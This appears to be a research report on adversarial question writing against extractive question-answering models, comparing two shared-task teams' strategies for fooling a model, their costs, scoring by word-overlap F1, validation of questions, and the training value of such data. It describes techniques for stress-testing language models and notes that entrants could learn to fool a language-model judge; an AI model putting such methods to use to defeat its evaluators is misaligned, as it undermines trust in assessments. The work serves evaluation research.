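Asking for a full answer exploits the model's tendency to pick short spans, which the longhorns' two shortcuts don't target. Fireworks asked, "What is the full location of the plot of this TV show?" The annotators marked "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean", but the model returned only "South Pacific Ocean". It found the right part of the passage and the right kind of answer, but left out part of the location. Whether this should count as a failure is debatable, and the software's overlap rule would have scored the answer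 at 60%.

Romero Diaz and colleagues attribute the model's preference for short answers to training on the word-overlap F1 metric. This is doubtful, because models of this type usually learn to predict where the answer begins and ends in the text, and researchers use F1 afterwards to compare the trained models. The preference more likely arose because most answers in the training data were short. Still, the annotators were right that the model preferred short answers, and it did so regularly enough for them to build a strategy on it.

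Questions that asked for both "what" and "why" exploited the same weakness and frequently made the model fail. The correct span has to cover an event and the reason for it, but the model tends to return only one of them. Because an answer must be one continuous span, this strategy works only when the passage states the event and the reason side by side.

Fireworks also succeeded with questions whose evidence lay in separate parts of the passage. In the *Doctor Who* passage, an annotator might ask who last played the Master before the character became a woman. The answer, John Simm, is a short name in one sentence, but a reader needs the next sentence as well to confirm it. As with the longhorns' questions about time and coreference, no single sentence both resembles the question and contains enough information to answer it.

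Annotators could change a question's register so that it shared fewer words with the passage. Using a five-year-old's vocabulary, an annotator could ask who the baddie was before the lady took over, which shares almost no content words with the passage. Fireworks found that the model answered correctly if a question used synonymous phrases or copied the sentence structure of the important part of the passage, even when the question also used a strategy that had worked elsewhere.

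This independently supports the longhorns' similarity shortcut and also refines it. The model could recognise a sentence that meant much the same as the question, even when the words differed. To make it fail, an annotator had to change the structure of the question or spread the evidence out. Fireworks often resorted to very complicated syntax, including constructions that English grammar normally rules out, which produced questions that few people would ask.

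The team's success also varied with the subject of the passage. It fooled the model with 5 of 7 questions on literature and 5 of 9 on music, but with only 8 of 23 on sports and 6 of 16 on history. The combined success rate was 63% for literature and music, against 39% for sports, history, film and television. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest this was because they knew more about some subjects than others, and because their passages on literature and music tended to tell a story, whereas those on the other four subjects were often lists of facts.

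That difference is suggestive at best, because the more successful group has only 16 questions. The perfect score on science comes from four questions and means very little. Still, the explanation fits the strategies. A narrative connects events through causes and pronouns, so an annotator can ask about more than a single fact. In a list, each fact tends to have its own sentence, and the model only needs to find the right one.

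### Why the teams disagreed about distractors

Fireworks found that the model was good at questions about names and dates, and at questions whose answer was a single short phrase. It did especially well when the phrase was an appositive, a description placed directly beside a name, as in "John Elway, the quarterback". It usually gave the correct answer to questions such as which political associate of Abraham Lincoln knew that Lincoln was ill on the way from Washington to Gettysburg, even when the paragraph contained several other names.

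The longhorns thought highly of distractors, but those in the Lincoln question don't mislead the model because the question describes its answer in detail. The illness, the journey and the two place names all point to one part of the passage, so the similarity shortcut leads the model to the right sentence. The longhorns' questions about the Opry and Hogwarts also include competing candidates, but they offer less help of this kind and require the model to reason about time or follow a reference before it can choose between them.

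The most plausible way to reconcile these results is that a distractor works only when the question gives the model no easier way to find the answer. This fits Jia and Liang's results, in which the added sentence about Jeff Dean closely followed the wording of the question about Elway and so attracted models that relied on similarity. The names in the Lincoln paragraph had no such resemblance to the question.

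Fireworks' own fifth strategy also suggests that distractors sometimes led the model to wrong answers. The team recommended asking about things that have several instances in a paragraph, where the other instances can act as distractors.

The teams may also disagree partly because they labeled questions differently. The longhorns' Opry question gives a date and asks for a place. Fireworks reported that the model did well on questions about dates, probably meaning mainly questions whose answer is a date. A model can be good at finding a date in a passage and still be poor at reasoning from one. Similarly, the longhorns might have labeled a question as a distractor attack when Fireworks would have put it under common sense or the whole paragraph.

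A simple test would be to write pairs of questions with the same answer, one worded like the passage and one worded very differently, and ask both about passages with and without competing names. If the reconciliation is right, competing names should affect the model much more on the differently worded questions. Neither team ran this comparison, and Fireworks gave no count of how often the model succeeded on names. Both teams also tested a single model from 2021, so even a clear result would have described only that model.

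### Do recent models still fail on such questions?

There appears to be no published test of either team's questions on a recent language model. The closest evidence is about garden-path sentences. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that both people and many language models struggled with them. The models' results when paraphrasing the sentences or drawing pictures of them matched their results on comprehension questions.

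The same researchers, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, followed this with a broader study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). They gave 31 models and a large group of native English speakers single sentences, each followed by a comprehension question. The sentences included four kinds of garden path and three other difficult structures. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of the garden-path questions and 93.7% of the questions about the other structures.

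With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points, depending on the kind of garden path, to an average of about 88%. Most smaller models gained less, and some did worse when they reasoned at length. Garden paths in isolated sentences are therefore mainly a problem for a strong model when it answers quickly.

People scored only 25.8% on the garden-path sentences, but under much harsher conditions than ordinary reading. Each sentence appeared one word at a time, at half a second per word, and they had five seconds to answer without being able to look back. A Track 1 validator could reread the question as often as necessary, so the low score does not show that a validator would misread a garden-path question. It does show how strongly such sentences mislead people at first.

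Some of the models' errors are also open to dispute. One test sentence is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question is whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran". But the man could still have been hunting that deer, and many people would consider it likely. A model that answers yes may have parsed the sentence correctly and then made a reasonable guess about the situation.

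One of the other structures resembles a small-scale distractor. In "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", the reader has to keep two similar people apart to know who climbed. People got this right 36.9% of the time, while GPT-5, under the same conditions, got it right every time, even at low effort. A competing noun in a single sentence no longer seems to be an obstacle for a model this strong. These results don't show whether the longhorns' harder combinations still work, because those spread competing candidates over a whole passage and separate them with a gap in time or a chain of pronouns.

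## What did a fooling question cost, and did working in groups help?

The Fireworks annotators timed their work, so their entry shows how long it took to get a fooling question as well as how often they succeeded. They also varied the number of people working on each question. The longhorns worked in groups of different sizes too, and thought that larger groups did better.

### Fireworks' comparison of group sizes

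Romero Diaz and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, a term for comparisons without the random assignment of a true experiment. The three annotators wrote 49 of their 100 official questions alone, 37 in pairs and 14 as a group of three. They measured efficiency as time per success:

$$E = \frac{T}{N}$$

where T is the total time spent at a given group size and N is the number of questions that fooled the model. A lower E is better. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

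| | Alone | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 49 | 37 | 14 |
| Fooled the model | 21 | 19 | 5 |
| Published seconds per success (E) | 1,537 | 2,778 | 4,424 |
| Success rate | 43% | 51% | 36% |
| E divided by group size, in seconds | 1,537 | 1,389 | 1,475 |

The published time per success, T, was 26 minutes for one person, 46 for a pair and 74 for three, so it rose almost in proportion to the number of people (1 : 1.8 : 2.9). This would be expected if T is person-time, with an hour's work by three people counted as three hours. If so, groups took about as long by the clock as one person did, between 23 and 26 minutes per success.

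This is an inference from the figures, but Romero Diaz and colleagues' description of pairs as almost as efficient as a single annotator supports it. That would be an odd description of a cost 81% higher unless they meant elapsed time.

Multiplying E by N reproduces the published totals of about 9 hours alone, 14 hours 40 minutes in pairs and 6 hours 9 minutes in threes, apart from what looks like a one-minute misprint in the solo figure. If these totals are person-time, Fireworks spent almost 30 person-hours on 45 successes, or about 40 minutes each. That would fall to about 32 minutes if the validator also accepted the ten questions that the team thought the software had wrongly scored as failures.

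At the solo rate, three people working separately for an hour would produce about seven fooling questions, compared with two or three if they worked together. A paid dataset would therefore cost less if people worked separately. Track 1 ranked teams by their success rate over 100 questions, regardless of time, so a contest team would benefit from working in groups if doing so raised its success rate even slightly.

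The data cannot show whether working in groups helped. Pairs had an eight-point advantage over solo work, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. With one more success, the group of three would have matched the solo rate exactly. Detecting a true difference between success rates of 45% and 55% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 questions at each group size, and each team had 100 in all.

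Practice probably mattered more than group size. Over successive solo sessions, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 0.44, then 0.50, then 0.61. The best solo session beat the average for pairs, so a comparison between group sizes depends heavily on when each kind of session took place. The mix of passages could also have affected the comparison, since Dynabench supplied texts at random and Fireworks did better on some subjects than on others.

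Romero Diaz and colleagues also examined how closely the annotators' confidence in their questions matched. People who have just worked on a question together share the same assumptions about it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the question is good, and the contest's outside validator was a better check.

### The longhorns' impression

Kovatchev and colleagues wrote their official questions in groups of one to about ten, and those present had to agree on a question before submitting it. They report "anecdotally" that attacks succeeded more often with more people in the room. They think this is because each person had a different theory of how the model would behave, and fooling it required thinking outside ordinary language use. They needed 5 to 10 minutes per passage and got faster over time.

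The longhorns' figure is much lower than Fireworks' 23 to 26 minutes per success, but it is per passage, and they sometimes wrote several questions on a promising one. It is also probably elapsed time, not total labor. Ten people who spend ten minutes on a passage use 100 minutes of labor, so a large group could easily have used more labor per success than Fireworks' group of three. The figure also leaves out the time the longhorns spent on pilot experiments before and after the contest.

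The two accounts do not really conflict, since Fireworks never tried a group larger than three and the longhorns did not publish success rates by group size. Both teams also changed who was in the group from session to session, so a good result might reflect one strong annotator rather than the number of people. Because Fireworks had only three members, the two effects are hard to separate. The longhorns' explanation is plausible, particularly for a team that mixed linguists with computer scientists, but testing it would require assigning people and passages to group sizes at random and alternating the order of sessions.

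### Were the experts cheaper than crowdworkers?

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports an 8.8% fooling rate for crowdworkers, which is the average of their individual rates. Pooling all 820 questions from the 32 workers gives 6.7%, so the people who wrote the most questions fooled the model less often than the rest.

Those crowdworkers took 112.6 seconds per question. At their pooled success rate, that is about 28 minutes per confirmed success, close to the 26 minutes for a Fireworks annotator working alone. The solo Fireworks annotators succeeded about six times as often but also spent about six times as long on each question. Expertise seems to have raised the success rate without reducing the working time per fooling question.

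That comparison is rough. The passages and the amount of preparation differed, as they did between the crowdworkers and the longhorns, and other differences bear on the cost:

- An expert had checked the crowdworkers' successes, while Fireworks' 45 were still awaiting validation.
- Fireworks probably left its practice sessions out of the hours it counted.
- The crowdworkers were working for small payments, while Fireworks was trying to win a contest.
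- If 112.6 seconds is a median, a few very slow questions could push the true cost per success well above 28 minutes.

The crowdworkers almost certainly cost less money. They were paid $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each confirmed success, or about $3.50 per success before platform fees and the cost of checking. Twenty-six minutes of a linguist's time would cost more than that at any normal professional salary.

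### Giving the annotator an assistant

Most of the cost comes from questions that fail to fool the model, so giving annotators a better starting point can lower it. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Models in the Loop* with Generative Annotation Assistants. The worker highlights an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and BART, a language model the researchers had trained to write questions, suggests a question to fit it. The worker can accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. A separate question-answering model then tries to answer the question, as in the ordinary loop.

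The researchers trained the assistant on SQuAD, on the *Beat the AI* questions (AdversarialQA), or on both. Workers first saw either the questions the assistant considered most likely, those the answering model got most wrong, or those it was least certain about. In some settings the software also suggested the answer.

Two baselines without an assistant brought the total to twenty settings. The researchers randomly assigned workers to settings and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Three other workers checked each question, and 1,559 people contributed to the final data. This is a far better design than either shared-task team could manage.

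Crowdworkers without help fooled the model in the loop, a version of ELECTRA, only 1.86% of the time. Bartolo and colleagues say the rate fell from 8.8% because ELECTRA was more robust and the questions were checked more strictly. At 1.86%, a validated fooling question took 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes. The table compares the unaided baselines with three assistants trained on AdversarialQA. F1 is the score of a new model, trained on each setting's 2,000 questions, on the hardest AdversarialQA test set, which was written against RoBERTa.

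| Setting | Seconds per question (median) | Validated error rate | Seconds per validated fooling question | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collection, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 | 21.1 |
| Adversarial collection, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 26.9 |
| Assistant, questions the model got wrong | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 28.1 |
| Assistant with suggested answers, likeliest questions | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 30.7 |
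| Assistant with suggested answers, questions the model got wrong | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 30.3 |

The best setting cut the time needed per fooling question from 81 minutes to 11. *Models in the Loop* reports over 30% faster annotation and fooling rates more than five times higher, but these results came from different settings. The fastest setting, at 38.5 seconds per question, tripled the fooling rate, while the setting with the highest fooling rate, 9.46%, was 28% faster than the baseline. Without suggested answers, the assistants saved little or no time per question and several slowed workers down, though workers still fooled the model more often in every case.

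Suggestions helped even when no model was in the loop. In one setting, workers wrote standard questions with help from an assistant trained only on SQuAD, which showed them suggested questions that the answering model had got wrong. Their questions fooled the model 4.02% of the time, more than twice the rate of unaided workers who were trying to fool it. The software that selected the suggestions had thus taken over much of the work of finding the model's weaknesses.

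The training results are mixed on whether the assisted questions are still worth having. On the AdversarialQA questions written against BERT, training on data from the best assisted setting gave 40.3 F1, compared with 34.2 for unaided adversarial collection. That is a clear gain, but the assistant had trained on AdversarialQA, so it may have learned to produce the kind of questions the test contains. Bartolo and colleagues observe that data from an assistant works best when the test resembles the assistant's training data.

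On MRQA, a collection of question-answering sets from other domains, unaided adversarial data gave 58.8. None of the assisted settings matched it, though one came within half a point. The same was true of the questions written against BiDAF. A high fooling rate did not guarantee better training data. The setting with the highest rate, 9.53%, scored 35.5 on the BERT questions, while a setting with a rate of 5.63% scored 40.3. Since 2,000 questions is a small training set, differences of a point or so mean little. In adversarial collection, the assistants clearly made fooling questions easier to collect, but their benefit to the trained model depended on the test.

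### Paying skilled writers for good questions

In his Seattle talk, Jordan Boyd-Graber took the opposite approach and relied on experienced writers. His abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* lists three purposes for incentives: getting people to use the system, to write interesting questions that humans can answer, and to challenge the machine. A bonus for each fooling question serves only the third purpose, unless a validator also enforces the second.

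The question-writing project behind the talk was *Trick Me If You Can*, which recruited enthusiasts of Quizbowl, an academic trivia contest in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The researchers gave prizes for questions read out at live matches between people and computers. Writers had no time limit and could submit a question even if they could not beat the system with it. The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 writers.

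The questions were not harder for people. In a test with 60 of them and 60 ordinary championship questions, players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The strongest system of the time had beaten a team of human experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions from the project. The writers knew what a fair question looks like and expected other players to hear theirs, so they had good reason not to fool the system with muddled questions.

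Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, turned this into a scoring rule. They held a competition in which people and machines answered the writers' questions, and then analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that answerer i gets question j right as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

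where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is its discriminability, or how strongly it rewards skill. If γ is zero, everyone has a 50% chance and the question reveals nothing about who is better. A set of questions Q then earns

$$\text{Score} = |Q|\,\frac{\mu+\kappa+\delta}{3}$$

Here μ is the average gap between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, κ is the average discriminability, and δ measures how widely the difficulty for people varies. The researchers put all three on a common scale before adding them. A writer who produces only impossible riddles should score low on κ and δ, and should gain little on μ because people fail too.

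The printed rule is flawed because it uses the absolute size of the gap, so a question that is easy for machines and hard for people gets as much credit on μ as the reverse. The discriminability values were also low. The most discriminating question shown has γ = 0.193, and on the published scales the best possible answerer would have only about a 60% chance of answering the easiest possible question correctly. Either the questions barely separated strong answerers from weak ones, or the paper's scales are not the ones used to compute the scores.

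The twelve writing teams produced 399 questions, and after editing, the researchers used 184 of them in the competition. Ninety of these stumped every machine but not every human team, as intended. Another 73 stumped all the machines and all the human teams. Sung and colleagues found 57% of the questions from trivia experts acceptable, against 38% from college students. They also report that strong language models discouraged writers, some of whom resorted to vague or subjective questions.

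*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) reports that five expert writers produced 399 questions, with prizes of $500, $250 and $100 for the three sets that did best on a related score. The earlier competition also had 399 questions, so this may be the same collection, although the two papers describe the writers differently. The prizes come to $2.13 per question, more than ten times the crowdworkers' base rate of $0.20, but a prize fund costs the same however many questions people write.

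None of these projects compared the same writers with and without a prize. The gap between trivia experts and students reflects experience at least as much as incentives. There are no published writing times for the experts, so their time per question can't be compared with Fireworks' 26 minutes or the assisted crowdworkers' 11.

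## How can one tell that the model was wrong and not the question?

Both teams' success rates and costs depend on how many questions fooled the model, which software counted before validation. It compared the model's span with the annotator's and treated the model as correct if their word-overlap F1 was above 40%. A wrong answer can pass this test if it shares enough words with the right one. A reasonable answer can also fail because the question is unclear or the annotator marked the wrong span.

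### Wrong answers that counted as right

Romero Diaz and colleagues print two of Fireworks' questions on which the software sided with a model that was wrong. One asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The annotators marked "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model returned "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". Articles do not count, so the marked answer has six words and the model's has four, all of them shared:

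$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 6} = 0.8$$

The model named the wrong film and scored twice the threshold.

The other question asked when a bridge's eastern walkway was open to pedestrians only. The marked answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST" (daylight saving time), and the model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm". If each clock time counts as one word, the marked answer has ten words, the model's answer has five, and they share four ("5:00", "am", "to" and one "pm").

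$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{5 + 10} \approx 0.53$$

The model's closing time was wrong by two and a half hours, or five and a half in summer, but the formula counts "3:30" as only one wrong word in five. If the annotators had marked only "5:00 am to 6:00 pm", the same answer would have scored 0.8.

When the model returns only part of the marked span, the rule is very lenient. All m of the model's words then occur among the n words of the marked answer, so the model passes if

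$$\frac{2m}{m+n} > 0.4, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m > \frac{n}{4}$$

The model's answer counts as correct if it is a fragment longer than a quarter of the marked answer. The team Fireworks liked to ask for full answers because the model tended to give short ones, but this earned an automatic point only if the team's marked answer was at least four times as long as the model's.

Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because "New York" and "New York City", the harmless pair that Bartolo and colleagues wanted to let through, also score exactly 0.8. No threshold can accept that pair and reject the Fellner answer, even though adding "City" still names the same place and adding "sequel to" names a different film.

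The span the annotator marks can also determine whether the model's answer counts as correct. In the longhorns' question about the debris belt, the model answered "narrow belts" and the team had marked "wide". The two share no words, so the longhorns got the point. Had they marked "wide belts", the model's answer would have scored 0.5 and counted as correct. In their question about the Grand Ole Opry, the marked answer was "then-suburban Hillsboro Theatre (now the Belcourt)". The model named a different venue, but even the correct answer "Hillsboro" would have scored about 0.33 and counted as wrong.

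### What this did to a team's score

Fireworks went through its 100 official questions and compared its own verdicts with the software's.

| | Annotators: model fooled | Annotators: model not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Software: model fooled | 45 | 2 |
| Software: model not fooled | 10 | 43 |

The team fooled the model 47% of the time by the software's count and 55% by the team's own count. Romero Diaz and colleagues attribute the ten successes that the software missed mainly to the F1 metric. The software also counted two successes that the team had missed through its own marking errors.

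The validation instructions in the DADC Workshop's *Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) Workshop at NAACL 2022* (2022) let entrants contest such misses with the MODELFOOLED note but left the decision to the validator. Fireworks's validated rate would be 55% if the validator agreed with the team on everything, and 45% if the validator rejected all ten appeals. That ten-point range is large in a contest where chance alone could easily separate equally skilled teams by seven points.

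The 55% is probably a little too high. The annotators were judging their own work, and they had good reason to look for successes that the software had missed but little reason to look for doubtful ones among the 45. The note has the same bias, since entrants would use it only to claim points.

Crowdworkers in the ordinary collection loop have no such note. If the software accepts a wrong answer as correct, the worker has to write another question, and the near miss is not recorded as a model error. Datasets built this way therefore probably contain too few wrong answers that were almost right, which are the mistakes a user is least likely to notice.

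### Could a language model do the marking?

Romero Diaz and colleagues argue that an expert's marked answer should be the standard, subject to validation, and that F1 suits crowdsourced answers better. They also doubt that any fixed threshold can work, because what a sufficient answer must include varies by question. They suggest training a language model to replace or assist F1.

Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models as judges. The closest test to the contest's task is *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which compared automatic scores with human judgments of answers to extractive questions. With a threshold of 0.3, the most lenient tried, F1 verdicts correlated with the human judgments at 0.451. The weakest of three language-model judges had a correlation of 0.653.

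F1 did poorly even at such a low threshold, which suggests that it was mostly rejecting answers that people accepted. Fireworks had the opposite complaint, that F1 accepted answers that people rejected. This is probably because adversarial annotators look for answers that are close but wrong, so testing judges on ordinary questions may not show how well they would mark adversarial ones.

Some language-model judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *ListQA* (2026), one such judge gave the same verdict as human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items, taken from three models' answers to questions that call for a list. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.793. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people on a different set of 1,994 items. But only 27 of the 54 judges it tested reached its top tier, so the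 choice of judge matters.

A more serious problem for an adversarial contest is that a judge's mistakes are not random. *CUS-QA* (2025) reports that its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, tended to misjudge the same questions whichever model had answered them, passing some wrong answers and failing some right ones. With enough practice, an entrant could learn which kinds of question the judge gets wrong and score points by fooling the judge instead of the model. F1 can also be exploited, but anyone can check an F1 score by hand. It would be safer to keep F1, use a language model to flag the verdicts it disagrees with, and have a person decide those cases.

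### Why the search for errors collects faulty questions

Better scoring does not help when the question is faulty. If a question has two good answers, or the annotator's answer is wrong, the model's answer can differ from the annotator's and still be correct. Annotators who keep every question on which the two answers differ will also keep these faulty ones.

One of the longhorns' questions shows how hard it is to tell whether the model or the question was wrong. The team asked which nine composers Aaron Copland was excited to be close to while studying in Paris. According to the passage, he was excited by the new French music of Ravel, Roussel, Satie and Les six, a group of composers of whom three are named, Milhaud, Poulenc and Honegger. The next sentence adds that Webern, Berg and Bartók also impressed him.

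The Longhorns marked the span from Ravel to Bartók as the answer, and it contains nine names. But Ravel, Roussel, Satie and the six members of Les six also make nine, and the passage connects only them with the word "excited". The contest's rule about the shortest correct span would favour stopping at "Les six".

The model returned only "Ravel, Roussel, and Satie", which is incomplete on either reading. This answer scores 0.33 against the longhorns' span, which counts as wrong, and 0.62 against the shorter one, which counts as right. A validator could reasonably accept the question, correct the answer or discard the question.

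How many apparent successes are faulty depends on how often the model really fails. Let f be the share of all submitted questions that are flawed, and e the share of sound questions that the model gets wrong. If the model's answer never matches the marked answer to a flawed question, then

$$\text{flawed share of apparent successes} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,e}$$

Suppose that 2% of questions are flawed and the model fails on 10% of the sound ones. The 10% is close to a measured rate: *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports that crowdworkers fooled the contest's type of model 8.8% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would appear to fail on all 20 flawed ones and would fail on 98 of the 980 sound ones. Of the 118 questions that seem to fool it, 20, or 17%, would be flawed. Flawed questions would then be more than eight times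 as common in this group as among all the questions submitted.

The assumption that the model always misses flawed questions is somewhat pessimistic. The model may choose the annotator's reading of an ambiguous question, and if it matched the marked answer on half of the flawed questions, the flawed share of apparent successes would fall to 9%. But that share rises quickly as models improve. Against a model that failed on only 1% of sound questions, two-thirds of the apparent successes would be flawed. The same arithmetic applies to recent exams whose makers removed every question that current models could answer.

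Fireworks' two marking errors were 2% of its questions but only 4% of the 47 successes that the software counted, because the team fooled the model often. Validation matters much more for people who rarely fool the model.

Two earlier collections allow a rough check of the calculation. Bartolo and colleagues gave three other crowdworkers the questions that had beaten the model, and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them gave the marked answer. Nie and colleagues required at least two people to confirm the correct label. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

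| Collection | Questions that appeared to fool the model | Share of those not confirmed | Unconfirmed, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, against BiDAF | 59.4% | 12% | 7.2% |
| *Beat the AI*, against BERT | 47.1% | 15% | 6.9% |
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 44.0% | 17% | 7.6% |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 1 | 29.7% | 38% | 11.4% |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 2 | 16.6% | 51% | 8.5% |
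| *Adversarial NLI*, round 3 | 17.5% | 51% | 8.9% |

In *Beat the AI*, the last column hardly changes as the model gets stronger. This matches the formula's assumption that people write faulty questions at a steady rate, so these questions make up a larger share of the apparent successes as real errors become rarer. By the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, checkers were rejecting about half of the apparent successes.

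The last column also suggests that 2% is optimistic for crowdworkers. If 7% of questions were flawed and the model still failed on 10% of sound ones, 43% of apparent successes would be flawed. That is an upper estimate, because checkers sometimes fail to confirm valid questions, especially hard ones. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure inevitably discards some valid questions. They measured answerability only on the validation and test questions.

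A strict filter also introduces bias. In the DADC Workshop's proceedings, Li and Michael warn that looking for disagreement with a model may collect too many ambiguous examples, while requiring people to agree may leave too few.

### What one expert can catch

The shared task relied on one expert validator. An expert can easily enforce most of the contest's rules, because violations such as a yes-or-no question, a near-duplicate, a need for specialist knowledge or a mismatched answer are visible in the question and passage. The expert can also reread a difficult passage and read the entrant's explanation, which a hurried crowdworker may not do.

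Expert review has an advantage over voting. Suppose that 70% of readers would give the marked answer to a question. The question has a 97% chance of being accepted if at least one of three checkers must agree, as in *Beat the AI*, a 78% chance if two must agree, and a 34% chance if all three must. But the votes don't reveal why 30% of readers disagreed. They may have made a mistake on a hard but fair question, or they may have found a second good answer. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness* uses a better criterion, that a person should be able to answer correctly "given sufficient time", which an expert can apply but people voting quickly cannot.

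A single expert is much less reliable at detecting ambiguity. A question is ambiguous when readers can interpret it differently, and an expert who immediately reads it as the author intended may never think of the other interpretation. This is more likely if the expert has already seen the marked answer.

*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021), presented at the workshop in a shorter version, studies entity linking, in which a system finds names in a text and connects each to its entry in a database, here Wikipedia. Researchers usually give a system credit only for links that exactly match those annotators made beforehand. Ding and colleagues instead showed finished links to crowdworkers, who could approve, replace or remove each one.

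The links came from two systems and from the official answers to eight datasets. The researchers treated the official answers as the output of a third system. One worker checked each document from each source. The workers judged 167,432 links in all, which cost $6,520. The two systems had performed poorly under exact matching, but workers approved nearly all of their links, often at a higher rate than the official ones.

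Ding and colleagues conclude that exact matching is too strict and that official answers are fallible. Both conclusions seem right, but the approval rates deserve some caution because people tend to accept an option they are shown, which Ding and colleagues call the default effect. This tendency should apply equally to all three sources, so it does not explain why the systems did as well as the official answers. However, workers could have approved links they would not have chosen themselves.

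In the entity-linking study, workers often approved a system's link that differed from the official one. A validator who reads a contest question together with its marked answer is in the same position as those workers. The marked answer is usually defensible, so the validator approves it and may not notice that the model's answer is defensible too. The contest would then credit an entrant with fooling a model that had given an acceptable answer.

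A validator who answered the question before seeing the marked span would not be swayed by it. Bartolo had suggested that entrants consider whether a person reading the question would select the same answer as its author, which amounts to the same test. The organisers did not specify in the rules whether their validator worked this way. They could also have shown the validator both the author's and the model's answers without revealing which was which, as in Ding and colleagues' design. If the validator approved both, the question was ambiguous and the model had not clearly failed.

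Checking finished answers also does little to find what is missing. Ding and colleagues chose not to let workers add links that a source had left out. When they pooled the approved links from all three sources, between 10% and 70% were missing from the official answers, depending on the dataset. In ACE2004, workers approved 96.4% of the official links, but the official set lacked nearly 65% of the pooled links. In Track 1, if the software passed a wrong answer and the entrant overlooked it, the validator had no explanation pointing to the error.

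## Does data written to fool a model make better training data?

A valid question that fools a model costs more to collect than an ordinary one, so it needs to be more useful. It could be more useful as training data, and Track 2 set out to test this by having teams compete to select training examples. Questions written to fool a model might stop the next model from relying on word matching, but they might also just teach it the habits of people who write trick questions.

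Five studies from 2020 to 2022 address this question. All of them used models of that time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers first train on a lot of general text and then fine-tune on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The studies used adversarial examples in the fine-tuning stage. For the stronger models, adversarial data usually raised scores on adversarial tests. Its effect on ordinary questions is less clear, largely because the studies compared it with different alternatives.

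### Ten thousand questions from each source

Bartolo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 questions from each of the three collections in *Beat the AI*. For comparison, they used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither training set size nor the passages could explain a difference. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds. The table gives RoBERTa's average word-overlap F1. DROP is another adversarially written set, in which many questions ask for a comparison, and Natural Questions was written with no model in the loop.

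| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

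On the hardest questions, those written against RoBERTa, training on adversarial questions nearly doubled RoBERTa's score. The model that annotators had tried to fool made little difference. RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Adversarial data can therefore remain useful when a better model appears.

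The SQuAD column shows the opposite trend. The stronger the model in the loop, the worse the resulting questions prepared RoBERTa for ordinary ones, with a loss of 2.8 points for the BiDAF questions and 10.7 for the RoBERTa questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stronger models lead annotators to write questions less like SQuAD's. They labelled 100 questions from each set by hand and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of the SQuAD sample but only 8% of the sample written against BiDAF, so a model trained on the adversarial questions gets little practice with easy ones.

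Faulty questions could also have contributed. They were probably more common among the questions that fooled stronger models, and the researchers checked answerability only for the validation and test questions, so RoBERTa may have trained on more wrong answers in the data collected against those models. Nobody separated this effect from that of the change in style.

BiDAF did worse when trained on the questions written against it than when trained on SQuAD questions. Its score on the matching test was 11.6 instead of 15.7, and its SQuAD score was 20.9 instead of 54.3. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, BiDAF had not already learned a lot about language, so a small set of hard examples was probably too little for it to learn from.

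### A randomised comparison

Different workers wrote SQuAD's questions several years before the adversarial questions, under different instructions. A difference between the two sets could therefore come from the workers or their pay as well as from the model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning workers to write questions with BERT in the loop, with ELECTRA in the loop, or with no model.

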